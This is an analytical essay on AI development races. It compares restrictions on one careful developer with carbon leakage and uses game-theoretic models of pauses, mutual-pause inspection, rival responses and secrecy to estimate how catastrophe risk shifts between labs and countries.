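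This explains why a law on A alone could raise the risk in the two-developer game at the start. The law cut A's risk from 10% to zero and left B's at 20%, so the overall risk would rise only if A's chance of winning fell by more than 25 points from 50%. It fell by 40 points, so the law raised the risk. In the version where hurrying helped less, it fell by only 20 points, and the law lowered the risk. If a law didn't make A more careful, any drop in A's chance of winning would raise the risk.

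### What carbon leakage adds

Economists have studied a similar problem in climate policy for more than thirty years. When some countries or firms have to cut their carbon emissions, others may emit more. Economists call this carbon leakage and measure it as the increase in emissions outside the policy divided by the reduction inside it. If regulated firms cut 100 tonnes and unregulated firms emit 25 more, leakage is 25%.

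The leakage rate corresponds to kd rather than d because it already accounts for how dirty the replacement production is, so the break-even point is always 100%. Ritz shows that if regulated firms don't become cleaner, leakage equals the share of output that moves multiplied by the ratio of unregulated to regulated firms' emissions per unit of output. *Incomplete Environmental Regulation, Imperfect Competition, and Emissions Leakage* finds that regulating only the cleaner producers can leave emissions higher than regulating nobody.

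Leakage can occur even if no factory moves. Hoel (1991), in *Global environmental problems*, studied a country that cuts emissions by more than its own interest requires, and Brandt (2003), in *Unilateral actions*, explains why other countries respond by cutting less. Each country cuts until the cost of cutting one more tonne equals the benefit to itself, and that benefit shrinks as the world's total cut grows. An extra cut by one country therefore makes further cuts less valuable to the others.

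In Brandt's version with two countries, let q be the total cut, B(q) the second country's benefit from it and C its cost of cutting. For each extra tonne that the first country cuts, the second changes its own cut by

B″/(C″ − B″),

where the double primes show how quickly the benefit or cost of one more tonne changes. If B″ is −1 and C″ is 1, the second country cuts half a tonne less, so half of the first country's effort is wasted. The offset in this version is always partial. By Brandt's account, Hoel's wider conclusion was that unilateral action at best lowers total emissions by less than the cut itself, and at worst raises them.

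Other economists have found reasons for optimism. Brandt argues that a country that cuts emissions can show others that cutting is cheap, if costs are similar everywhere and the first country knows more about them. But the country that expects the best response from others is the most likely to go first, and it will probably be disappointed. In *Free trade and global warming*, Copeland and Taylor (2005) divide a country's response into free riding, substitution and an income effect. The income effect can work against the other two, since people who become richer may want stricter environmental rules.

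Estimates of leakage vary widely. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, cites a model of the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty that required emissions cuts only from industrialised countries. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) pools 25 modelling studies of schemes in which firms trade permits to emit. *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* (Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu, 2025) estimates leakage from trade data for 49 countries between 2000 and 2020. The other estimates in the table come from Ritz's calculations for sheet steel in the European Union, a model of a carbon tax in Denmark alone (*Carbon leakage in a small open economy*, 2020), and Babiker's model of energy-intensive industries (*Climate change policy, market structure, and carbon leakage*, 2005).

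| Source | Policy or industry | Estimated leakage |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Kyoto Protocol | 10.5%, with a range of 5% to 15% |
| Hemmerlé and colleagues | Manufacturing in 49 countries | Median of about 3%, mean of 14% |
| Chen and colleagues | Emissions trading schemes | Mean of 27%, with a range of −8% to 90% |
| Ritz | European sheet steel | About 75% if firms become no cleaner; 25–30% or more if they cut emissions per tonne by up to 20% |
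| *Carbon leakage in a small open economy* | Carbon tax in Denmark | About 70% |
| Babiker | Energy-intensive industry under the Kyoto Protocol | Up to 130% |

Nearly all of these estimates are below 100%, so most partial climate policies seem to reduce global emissions, though by less than they reduce emissions at home. In the studies that Chen and colleagues pooled, covering another ten percentage points of the world's emissions lowered estimated leakage by nearly five points. One of those studies found that leakage through competition between firms would fall from 28% to 3% if China joined the European Union's efforts. By the same logic, a few countries that together host most of the capable AI developers could restrict them with much less displacement than one country acting alone.

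Babiker's leakage rate of 130% is the exception. At that rate, a cut of 100 tonnes adds 130 tonnes elsewhere, so the policy raises emissions. His model assumes that a few large firms dominate each industry and that their costs per unit fall as they produce more. These assumptions fit AI well, because it has few leading developers and training a model costs far more than serving one more customer. This resemblance is a reason to distrust the lower estimates as a guide to AI, although 130% is the highest rate his model produced rather than a typical one.

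Ritz's models give another reason for caution. In his main model, firms sell identical products and choose how much to produce. When regulated firms produce less, the price rises and the others produce more. If demand falls linearly with price, one unregulated firm replaces half of the lost output, two replace two thirds and four replace 80%. If AI behaved like this, a restriction with one unrestricted rival would break even at a differential of only 2. Ritz also finds that leakage can be much lower when products differ strongly, which is probably truer of the most capable AI models than of the cheap ones.

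Studies of policies already in force have found mixed results. Chen and colleagues found no significant effect of emissions trading on international trade in goods, but clear evidence that firms shifted investment. Some investment moved away from China's pilot schemes even though permits there cost only about $5 a tonne on average. The European Union gave vulnerable industries many free permits, which may partly explain the lack of an effect on trade, so that finding isn't strong evidence that these industries could have borne the full price. If AI follows this pattern, companies could already be planning their next data centres elsewhere in the first months of a restriction, even if little displacement was visible.

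### Where the comparison with carbon breaks down

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage to the climate wherever it is emitted, and firms can measure it. The hazard from a unit of AI capability depends on who holds it and what they do with it, and nobody can measure it directly. A steelworks under weak rules might emit twice as much per tonne of steel as a cleaner one, but it could hardly emit 66 times as much. Economists who study carbon mostly argue about how much output moves, but for AI the difference in safety between developers could matter just as much, and there is much less agreement about how to estimate it.

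Climate damage depends on total emissions, so a country that cuts its own does some good even if no other country follows, provided that leakage (the resulting rise in emissions elsewhere) stays below 100% of the cut. Under the weakest-link rule for AI, risk depends on the least careful developer, so restricting a careful one may do no good even without leakage. Restricting a careful developer can also take away tools that people use to defend themselves, whereas producing less steel doesn't make anyone more vulnerable to climate change.

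Much of carbon leakage has no close equivalent in AI. Böhringer and Rosendahl (2026), in *Understanding Carbon Leakage*, find that most leakage from European climate policy usually comes through fuel markets. Regulated countries burn less coal and gas, which lowers the price, so other countries burn more. The closest AI equivalent is the market for advanced chips, where other developers could buy more if restricted developers bought fewer. Böhringer and Rosendahl find that leakage through fuel markets is larger when supply responds little to price, as chip supply probably does in the short run. But governments can use export controls to keep chips from reaching particular countries, so the chips that restricted developers don't buy needn't go to their least careful rivals.

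Taxes on carbon-intensive imports reduce estimated leakage by about eight percentage points in the studies Chen and colleagues reviewed. Rules on which AI models people may use within a country have a similar purpose, but customs officers can inspect a shipment of steel much more easily than a downloaded file.

In Hoel's model, one country's restraint leads others to cut emissions less, but in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, one lab's restraint leads its rivals to slow down too, presumably because a lab that has dropped back threatens them less. If labs hurry mainly because they are racing, estimates of carbon leakage would therefore be too pessimistic as a guide to AI.

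Comparisons with industries such as steel may understate the lasting harm of restricting a careful AI developer. A steel company that loses orders to a dirtier competitor can win them back when the rules change, and the extra emissions stop. But a less careful AI developer that gains customers because of a restriction keeps what it learned from the research they paid for after the restriction ends.

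## When a leader slows and a less careful follower catches up

Unlike a steel company, whose rivals gain when its customers order elsewhere, an AI developer can lose ground while keeping all its customers and staff if it slows down and its rivals don't. Anthropic slowed a little in November 2026, when it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment (making AI behave as people intend), according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

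The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that an extra year or two of alignment work before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a full stop, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Unless those states slow down too, the leader can take the extra time and stay ahead of them only if its lead is at least that long.

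Li Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* models how much time a leading country has and how using that time changes the world's risk. It adds a second country to Gan's earlier model of the takeoff period, in which a leader moving at full speed gets through the period in 18 months and runs a 75% risk of catastrophe.

### How the follower advances

The follower starts six months behind and always races at full speed. It advances partly through its own research, at speed *a*, and partly through diffusion, or picking up what the leader has already discovered. Diffusion closes a fixed share, *δ*, of the capability gap, *G*, each month, so the follower's total speed is *a* + *δG*. With Gan's value of 10.6% for *δ*, diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress.

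When the leader slows down, the follower has less to copy and slows down as well. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives this as a reason for the United States to slow down even without an agreement, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to steal or distil (use as a source of training data). The more the follower relies on copying, the more this effect limits the shift of capability to the less careful developer.

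The follower also learns about safety at half the leader's usual rate, so the safety differential grows over time. If both have the same capability and are advancing at the same speed, the model's formulas make the follower's system about 1.7 times as hazardous as the leader's after one year and 2.8 times after two. If the leader spends the first year on safety research instead of capability, the differential reaches about 5.5. That increase comes entirely from the leader becoming safer, so a large differential isn't by itself a reason to oppose the pause that produced it.

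### How long the leader can stop

Suppose the leader halts completely. The gap then shrinks at the follower's speed:

dG/dt = −(a + δG).

If the gap is G₀ when the leader halts, it is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ

after t months. The follower catches up when this reaches zero, which happens when e^(δt) = 1 + δG₀/a. The catch-up time is therefore

T = ln(1 + δG₀/a)/δ.

People usually measure a lead as the time the follower would need to close the gap at its initial speed, which is G₀/(a + δG₀) months. Catching up takes longer than this because the follower has less to copy as it gets closer. The table shows a six-month lead, with an initial gap of 100 points and the follower's own research held constant.

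| Months since the leader halted | Points behind | Monthly gain from own research | Monthly gain from copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3.4 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 59 | 3.4 | 7.8 |
| 6 | 31 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| 9 | 12 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 0 | 3.4 | 0 |

At its initial speed of 16.7 points a month, the follower would have caught up in six months. It covers more than two thirds of the distance in that time, but needs another six months to cover the rest. If it did all its own research and copied nothing, a six-month lead would allow only a six-month pause.

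The 12 months are an input to the model. The AI Futures Project judged that the United States leads China by four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan worked backwards from those figures to the amount of copying, or diffusion, that would make them consistent. With a constant research speed, diffusion has to supply 94% of the follower's progress if the lead is four months, 80% if it is six and 58% if it is eight. Nobody has measured the real share. The formula therefore shows how a six-month lead could allow a year's pause, but it isn't evidence that the American lead would allow one.

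The leader can also gain time by making itself harder to copy. If better security halved diffusion, the leader's longest safe pause would rise from 12 months to about 15, and the chance of a global catastrophe with that pause would fall from 29% to 18%. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, as chip controls might, would extend the pause to 13.4 months and reduce the risk to 24%. Security therefore seems to help more than chip controls, but the model doesn't include how costly or difficult each would be. A 10% cut in either diffusion or the follower's own research would add about 0.6 months to the pause.

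A leader that slows down without stopping can stay ahead indefinitely if it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, which advances at speed a. If the leader moves at a steady speed v, the gap settles towards (v − a)/δ. This is negative if v is less than a, so the follower eventually overtakes. In the full model, where computing power grows and better AI speeds up research, the leader has to use about 0.85% of its computing power for capability research to stay ahead.

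That is very little, but the best common rule in Gan's model of competing labs allows only 0.06%. That rule would let a foreign follower overtake after about 13.6 months. If the leader keeps its usual safety budget and has to finish first, its best constant share for capability research is 2.5%, which gives a global risk of 57%.

### What each policy does to the world's risk

The next table shows the results if the danger ends when the first country completes the takeoff period. The last two columns give the probability that each country's AI causes the first catastrophe, so they add up to the global risk, apart from rounding.

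| What the leader does | Global risk | Caused by leader's AI | Caused by follower's AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 67% | 13% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 19% | 10% |
| Pauses for 12 months and serves customers | 71% | 53% | 18% |
| Keeps racing, but spends 25% of computing power on safety, taken from customers | 57% | 41% | 16% |
| Spends 5% on capability and 25% on safety | 41% | 11% | 31% |
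| Obeys a monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 49% | 47% |
| Uses only older models for AI research | 87% | 51% | 36% |

The two 12-month pauses give such different results because computing power doubles every six months in the model, whatever the leader does. After a year's pause, the leader has four times as much as when it stopped. By the model's formulas, it then completes the takeoff period in about 11 months instead of 18, so the pause delays the finish by only about five months. But the leader also loses about seven months of safety learning.

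If the leader serves customers during the pause, it gains only six months' worth of safety learning, because that learning runs at half speed when no computing power is dedicated to it. The leader therefore reaches the final stage knowing slightly less about safety than if it had never paused. The remaining benefit seems to come mostly from spending fewer months with dangerous systems in use. If the leader spends the pause on safety research, it reaches the final stage with about twice the safety knowledge it would otherwise have, and the hazard there is about 80% lower at a given speed. A law that stops capability research without directing the freed computing power to safety could therefore achieve much less than its supporters expect.

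Moving computing power from customers to safety lowers the risk by 23 points without slowing the leader. The leader loses revenue, though, and the model leaves out the research this revenue would have funded, so the real benefit is probably smaller. Even so, a rule requiring this shift avoids most of the problem of a rival catching up, since the follower doesn't catch up any sooner.

The monthly risk ceiling slows the leader just enough to keep its hazard below a limit, and moves the freed computing power into safety research. If the leader were the only country developing AI, the ceiling would cut its risk from 75% to 65%. With a follower racing, the ceiling raises the global risk from 80% to 97%. The rule on older models, which makes the leader use AI from some months earlier for its research, would cut the leader's risk from 75% to 68% with no follower, but raises the global risk from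 80% to 87% with one.

The shift in risk can be measured like carbon leakage, as the increase in risk from the follower's AI divided by the decrease in risk from the leader's. Under the ceiling, the leader's risk falls by 18 points and the follower's rises by 34, a leakage rate of almost 190%. With 5% on capability and 25% on safety, the leader's risk falls by 56 points and the follower's rises by 18, a rate of about 32%. These rates are rough because once one country causes a catastrophe, the other can no longer cause the first one. But the follower and the size of the lead are the same in both cases, so the design of a restriction can matter as much as the rival's carelessness.

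### Why delay late in development does worst

At full speed, the leader covers the second half of the capability range in about three months. By the model's equations, the follower has covered only a little over a third of the range when the leader finishes. The leader's finish ends the race, so the follower never reaches the most dangerous stages.

The hazard ceiling slows the leader mainly at high capability, where the hazard would otherwise exceed the limit. The leader then spends a long time near the top of the range, where the follower can catch up by copying from a very advanced system. The result is two highly capable systems instead of one, and the second belongs to a country that knows less about safety. Fixed limits on computing power spread the delay over the whole period, so the follower has less to copy early on.

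The AI Futures Project argues for nearly the opposite timing. It considers a limit on assessed risk the best rule if governments can run it well, and criticises fixed computing limits because they add time mostly while capability is low. It wants the extra time later because going too fast is more dangerous then, and because more capable AI can help with safety research, which makes each extra month more valuable.

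Gan's calibration leaves out the second reason because it assumes safety research is equally productive at every level of capability. If advanced AI made that research much more productive, late delay would look better. The ceiling in the model also stays fixed as the follower approaches, whereas the AI Futures Project would relax its limit if China sped up. So the 97% is a warning about a rigid ceiling and applies much less to one that a government adjusts as its lead shrinks.

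The AI Futures Project also concedes that spending more time at low capability might be better if developers can't prevent theft and distillation. It says American companies are far from secure against other states, and that slowing down while improving security could even give the United States a larger lead later. If the company with the best model can't protect it, the company may lose much of the lead it gains by racing.

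The best time to pause also depends on the length of the takeoff period. With the 18-month period, the leader does best by pausing at the start. When Gan doubled the period to 36 months, the best starting date moved to month 14.8, and the pause lowered the global risk from 87% to 49%. A simple rule to pause early would therefore be wrong in the slower case.

### If the follower stays dangerous after the leader finishes

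The low figure for a pause with safety research depends heavily on the assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger from both. *Agreements Have a Clock* suggests that the winner might do this through a defensive intervention. The winner would have to be able and willing to stop another state's AI programme, or its AI would have to be good enough at defence to make the follower's failures harmless, and neither seems safe to assume.

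If the follower instead continues until it completes its own takeoff period, the any-failure rule applies throughout. The results then depend much more on how careful the follower is.

| What the leader does | Follower learns safety half as fast | Follower learns as fast as the leader's usual rate | Slower follower also adopts half of the leader's safety progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 99% | 94% | 94% |
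| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 94% | 62% | 47% |
| Spends 7.7% on capability and 25% on safety | 90% | 51% | 35% |

When the follower is less careful, the leader's pause lowers the risk by only five percentage points. The chance of avoiding catastrophe rises from about 1% to 6%, a large proportional gain that still leaves catastrophe very likely. Once the leader has made its own AI safer, most of the remaining risk comes from the follower's AI, and the leader's extra caution can't reduce that risk.

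If the follower learns safety at the leader's usual rate, the pause lowers the risk by 32 percentage points. The pause helps more when the follower is more careful, because the follower also gains time to learn. With less to copy from the leader, it advances more slowly and knows more about safety by the time it reaches the dangerous stages. In a full-speed race, making the follower as careful as the leader lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%, because neither country has enough time to learn.

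The last column of the table is the best case for sharing safety methods. If the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress, the risk left by a pause falls from 94% to 47%. The model assumes that none of this sharing helps the follower build more capable AI. In practice some of it probably would, but the reduction in risk is large enough that a leader could tolerate some capability leaking to the follower.

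### What the percentages depend on

All of these inputs are illustrative, including the benefit of a pause. The AI Futures Project estimated that capping each company's assessed risk could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Gan assumed that a year's pause at the usual safety budget, with no growth in computing power, would do the same for the leader, and chose a productivity for safety research that produces this result. If safety research is much less productive than Gan assumed, pausing achieves less in every row of these tables. No measurement supports the further assumption that the follower learns about safety at half speed.

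*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows that slowing down doesn't by itself make each advance to a stronger system less dangerous, so delay helps only through what people learn or do during it. Researchers have no measure of how much a month of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe.

The follower is also set to race whether the leader stops, slows down or publishes everything, and its speed changes only with how much it has to copy. Gan's percentages for a leader acting alone therefore apply to a rival that keeps racing regardless. This assumption is pessimistic if a real government would slow down in return, but optimistic if it would see a chance to win and invest more. Roussel and colleagues let both sides choose, and in their model both usually pause when they are nearly level.

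The ranking of policies is probably more reliable than the percentages, though parts of it could change too. A pause spent on safety should do better than the same pause spent on customers under almost any assumptions, as long as safety research works. The finding that a ceiling does more harm than good is much less certain, because it depends on a fixed ceiling, a fast takeoff and a follower that can exploit the delay.

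### Pauses that both sides keep

If both countries stop capability research and continue working on safety, the follower can't catch up. A 12-month mutual pause lowers the global risk to 27%, barely better than the 29% from the leader pausing alone. The main advantage of a mutual pause is that it can last longer. The leader can't safely pause alone for more than 12 months, but a 24-month mutual pause lowers the risk to 7%, and a 36-month one to 2.3%. These figures again assume that the first country to finish ends the danger. If it doesn't, the 24-month pause leaves a risk of 79%, because the less careful follower still has to complete its own takeoff period after the pause.

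A mutual pause also becomes easier to break the longer it lasts. Neither country's AI improves, so the visible gap stays the same, but both keep adding computing power. If the follower secretly restarts in the second year, it has more computing power than it would have had in the first, so it reaches the leader's frozen level faster and the leader has less time to discover the breach and respond.

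*Agreements Have a Clock* uses a small game to work out how much inspection would deter cheating. With invented payoffs, each country gets 2.5 if both comply and 1 if both race. One that breaks out without an effective response gets 3.2, and one that is caught in time ends up back in the race with 1. If inspectors catch a cheat in time with probability q, cheating doesn't pay when

3.2(1 − q) + 1q ≤ 2.5,

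which means that q has to be at least 32%. Inspectors have less time to reach this probability later in the pause, so they must find violations faster.

| Months into the pause | Time for a secret programme to catch up | Slowest average detection time that still deters cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 31 months |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 27 months |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months |
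| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months |

The average detection time can be longer than the catch-up time because a 32% chance of being caught is enough to make cheating unprofitable. But a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. To reduce its chance of success to 10%, inspectors would need to find a secret programme within about five months on average at the start of the pause, falling to two and a half months after two years of the pause. Governments facing a possible catastrophe might well insist on something closer to that standard, which would cost far more than either country is willing to pay in Gan's example.

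Even the weaker standard eventually becomes too expensive. At the example's monitoring cost, the agreement is worth keeping until month 18.9. Halving that cost extends this to month 31.8, while doubling it means the countries never agree. If the agreement also requires the follower to match the leader's safety research, and both sides can verify this, cooperation becomes more valuable and lasts until month 25.5. The exact dates mean little because the payoffs are invented, but an agreement whose inspections stayed the same for five years would get weaker every year.

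A follower catches up sooner when it is more like the leader. At the start of a pause, a follower six months behind, with as much computing power as the leader and no need to copy, would be 4.4 months from catching up. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, and if monitoring cost the same as in that example, no agreement would work. A country that loses its lead in computing power before negotiations start could therefore find a pause much harder to enforce.

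Fear of the race can also weaken an agreement. The threat to resume development deters cheating only if the other side believes it. The game assumes a 40% chance of catastrophe when both countries race. If that chance is instead 80%, as in the main simulation, a leader that discovered a breach early in the pause would prefer to keep waiting because racing would be too dangerous. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and rising monitoring costs then end the agreement at month 10.4.

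A breakout might matter less than the game assumes. If the follower cheated from the first day of a 36-month pause and the leader didn't respond, the follower would overtake it. But the leader would still finish first, in month 39.6, because it would restart with far more research capacity and the follower would no longer have anything to copy. The shrinking response time is dangerous mainly if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for instance in a military attack.

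Better algorithms also make secret programmes harder to find. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) estimates that the chip clusters inspectors must look for would shrink about threefold each year, to about a ninth of their original size after two years, because the same capability would need fewer chips. The proposal therefore restricts some AI research as well as the use of chips. This would slow the trend, but research is harder to monitor than large-scale training because it can take place in many more buildings.

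Computing power that builds up during a pause is also dangerous after the pause ends. The AI Futures Project warns that a large unused stock could produce a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed, so its plan for an international agreement includes a way for each side to destroy the other's computing power. Limiting new chips during the pause would be less drastic. In Gan's model, the response time shrinks only because computing power grows, so if neither country added any, a secret programme would need as long to catch up in the third year as in the first.

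## How rivals respond when one developer holds back

In Gan's model of two countries, the follower races at full speed whatever the leader does, but real rivals can react. If they speed up to win what a restrained developer has given up, displacement gets worse. They may also slow down because the restrained developer threatens them less. Displacement is then negative, because restricting one developer also reduces the hazard from the others.

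### When one of three labs slows down

Gan's model of three competing labs does let rivals react. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* makes one lab devote a smaller share of its computing power to capability research than it would choose, then calculates the other two labs' best responses. The table's figures for the restrained lab's chances of winning come from putting those shares into the model's formulas.

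| Restrained lab's share on capability | Rivals' share | Restrained lab's chance of winning | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three labs had the same limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 33% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 19% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 14% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 1% | 57% | 6% |

The last row uses the pace that would be best for the labs if all three kept to it. When only one does, the risk falls by 18 percentage points, which is 27% of the reduction under the common rule. Most of that drop comes from the restrained lab itself, since the risk would still have fallen to about 61% if its rivals had stayed at 50%. In cumulative hazard, the rivals' slowdown adds a little over a fifth to the restrained lab's own reduction, so leakage is roughly −20%.

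The 27% figure slightly understates the effect of restraint, because when risk is this high, a given cut in hazard lowers the probability of catastrophe less than it would at low risk. Measured in cumulative hazard, restraint by one lab out of three achieves about 41% of the common rule's reduction.

The restrained lab finishes about four years after its rivals, and its chance of commercial leadership falls from a third to about 1%. A voluntary pledge to keep that pace wouldn't last, because one more month of delay would cut cumulative hazard by only 0.25%, while a racing lab would accept a month's delay only for a cut of about 8.3%.

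The model also leaves out customers, staff and investment moving from the restrained lab to its rivals, which is how capability usually shifts, and it treats all three labs as equally careful. The −20% therefore covers only the displacement that comes from rivals changing their pace, and a shift of customers could easily outweigh it.

### Why rivals may speed up instead

Whether the other labs slow down depends on how large the prize is. Let p be a lab's chance of winning, Π the prize and B what the lab is worth without it. A month's head start raises p by κp(1 − p), where κ measures how much an early finish helps. As a proportion of everything the lab expects to receive, that is worth

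κΠp(1 − p)/(B + Πp).

When one lab holds back, the others' chances of winning rise, which has two opposite effects on their incentive to speed up. A month's head start changes the odds most when a lab has an even chance of winning, so speed becomes more valuable to a lab whose chance rises from one in three towards one in two. But a lab with better odds also expects to receive more, so the same gain matters less to it and it would lose more in a catastrophe.

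If one of the three labs drops out of contention entirely, the value of a month's head start to each of the others falls from 2.5% to 2.25%, using Gan's values (κ = 0.075 and a prize three times B). It falls because p(1 − p) rises by 12.5%, from 0.222 to 0.25, while B + Πp rises by 25%, from 2B to 2.5B. This small drop is enough to lower the rivals' speed from 50% to about 35%, because the benefit of another month's delay varies little over that range.

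For a small amount of restraint by one of N evenly matched labs, the others slow down if

Π/B > N(N − 2),

and speed up if Π/B is smaller. With two labs the right-hand side is zero, so a rival always slows at least a little. With three labs the prize has to be more than three times B, with four more than eight times, and with five more than fifteen times. Gan's three labs sit exactly on the boundary, so a very small restraint gets no response from them at all.

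So a rival is more likely to match restraint in a contest between two dominant developers than in a crowded field. Nobody can say with much confidence whether today's companies would match it, because that would require separating a company's value as the leader from its value as one of several survivors.

Rivals may also not respond at all. In the earlier example from Choi and colleagues in which both firms rush to release, a firm that held back would lose customers without delaying its rival's product. Choi and colleagues find that such a rush is more likely when the firms' products rely on similar technology.

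### Why a credible commitment can slow a rival

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that ways to commit to caution can improve welfare in some environments. As UChicago Harris describes the result, if one company can convincingly commit to more safety and less speed, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. A game simpler than their model, with invented rules and numbers, shows a likely reason.

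Firms A and B each decide what share of their resources to spend on speed. A firm's chance of finishing first is its part of the total speed, and the chance that its system causes a disaster equals the share it spent on speed. Winning safely is worth 100 and anything else is worth nothing. If B spends y, then A expects 100x(1 − x)/(x + y) from spending x, and its best choice is

x = √(y² + y) − y.

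If neither can commit, both spend a third. The table shows what happens if A can commit to less.

| A's share on speed | B's best reply | Chance of disaster | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% (no commitment) | 33% | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 25% | 31% | 28% | 33.5 | 38.2 |
| 10% | 23% | 19% | 27.1 | 53.7 |

B slows down because it is now more likely to win. Extra speed adds less to its chances, and the danger of its own system matters more because B is more likely to build it. A gains slightly from a modest commitment, but B gains far more. If A commits to less than about 23%, it ends up worse off than in the race.

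A's commitment will slow B only if A can't quietly drop it. Once B has settled on 31%, A would do best to go back up to about 33%, and if B expects that, it won't slow down. A published policy that the company can revise whenever it likes is therefore a weak commitment. A law or a contract with penalties would work better, so a restriction on one developer might slow its rivals more than that developer's promise would.

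UChicago Harris similarly reports that a public project that puts safety ahead of speed could encourage private competitors to be more cautious. In the simple game, this effect depends on whether the public project replaces a private firm or joins the race as an extra competitor. Three private firms would each spend 40% on speed, giving a 40% chance of disaster. If a public project that spends 10% on speed replaced one of them, the other two would cut their spending on speed to 36% and the risk would fall to 33%. But if the same project joined a race between two private firms, those firms would raise their spending on speed from 33% to 36%, and the risk would barely change.

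### When expectations decide the outcome

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh ask when two firms would hold back without a law requiring it. In their model, each firm continuously chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race) and can react to the other's choices. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. There is no danger until the more capable firm gets ahead of what safety knowledge can handle, after which both firms face a hazard that would end all their profits.

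A firm's profits grow at a rate α for each unit of capability it adds and shrink at a smaller rate β for each unit its rival adds. If both race, each firm's profits grow at α − β. If both keep pace with safety, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, profits grow at g(α − β) and there is no hazard. With a discount rate r and a constant hazard λ beyond the safe level, the two options are worth

1/(r + λ − (α − β)) for racing and 1/(r − g(α − β)) for pacing,

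per unit of current profit. Racing together is worth more if λ is less than (1 − g)(α − β). In that case, the firms can't sustain lasting restraint from a level start, because either one would do better by racing whatever the other did.

The second threshold applies to a firm that expects its rival to race regardless. The rival's advance then harms the firm equally whether or not it slows down, so by slowing down it loses (1 − g)α in growth. If the hazard is higher than that, a leading firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. If α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the first threshold is 0.5 and the second is 1.

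| Hazard beyond the safe level | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| 0.5 to 1 | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 1 | Pacing, while racing regardless no longer makes sense |

If safety research moved at a speed of 0.9 instead of 0.5, the thresholds would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so firms could sustain restraint at much lower levels of danger. If the hazard grows as capability gets further ahead of safety, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable.

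The middle range matters most for a developer deciding whether to go first. With a hazard of 0.9 and a leader that is slightly ahead of its rival and at the edge of what is safe, racing on is worth 0.345 per unit of the leader's current profit. Keeping pace with safety until the rival draws level is worth 0.370 if the rival then slows down too, but only 0.340 if the rival keeps racing. Whether restraint is sensible here therefore depends on what the leader thinks its rival will do next.

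Public statements might help by changing expectations. Fudenberg and Koh note that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk voiced support soon after Amodei called for pacing. But in the experiments on group effort described earlier, groups often failed to settle on the best outcome even after announcing their intentions.

Even when restraint works in this model, the leader loses its lead, because both firms hold back only after the follower has caught up. This does no harm in the model, where the firms are equally careful and the danger depends only on how far the more capable one is ahead of safety knowledge. If the follower were less careful, the danger could rise as it caught up, before both firms began to hold back. In the model, a leader that is already too far ahead of safety knowledge never stops racing, because it would give up too much growth and face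 too much danger while it waited for safety knowledge to catch up. So a developer that plans to slow down eventually may no longer want to when the time comes.

### How secrecy weakens restraint

Companies use new models internally before releasing them, so rivals learn of their progress late. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay, L, between building a capability and deploying it. A firm that secretly starts racing can build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival notices, and the rival never closes that gap, even if it starts racing too.

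If the hazard is below the lower threshold, the firms cannot sustain restraint, no matter how short the delay is. If it is above the upper threshold, they can sustain restraint with any delay, because racing is too dangerous to be worth a head start. Between the thresholds, they can sustain it only if the delay is short enough. With the values above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard, the formula gives a longest tolerable delay of 0.09 units of time when the hazard is 0.6, 0.27 when it is 0.75 and 0.61 when it is 0.9. The units mean little in practice, but the firms can tolerate a delay about seven times as long at the highest of these hazards as at the lowest.

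Firms can gain by revealing their internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outside evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models, track research inside a company. This seems more useful than publishing the research, since the evaluator could confirm that a company had slowed down without giving its rivals anything to copy.

### Safety rules that others offset

A rule that requires more safety without limiting speed can also change other developers' choices. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for each company to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI.

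In Gan's three-lab model, suppose an accord led every lab to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power by using less to serve customers. If the labs kept the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 46%. But they would go faster in response, as they do when safety research improves, raising capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing power. The risk would then fall only to 54%. The accord would still be worth having on these numbers, since the extra speed cancels only about a quarter of the reduction in risk. Adding a common limit on speed would bring the risk down to about 4%.

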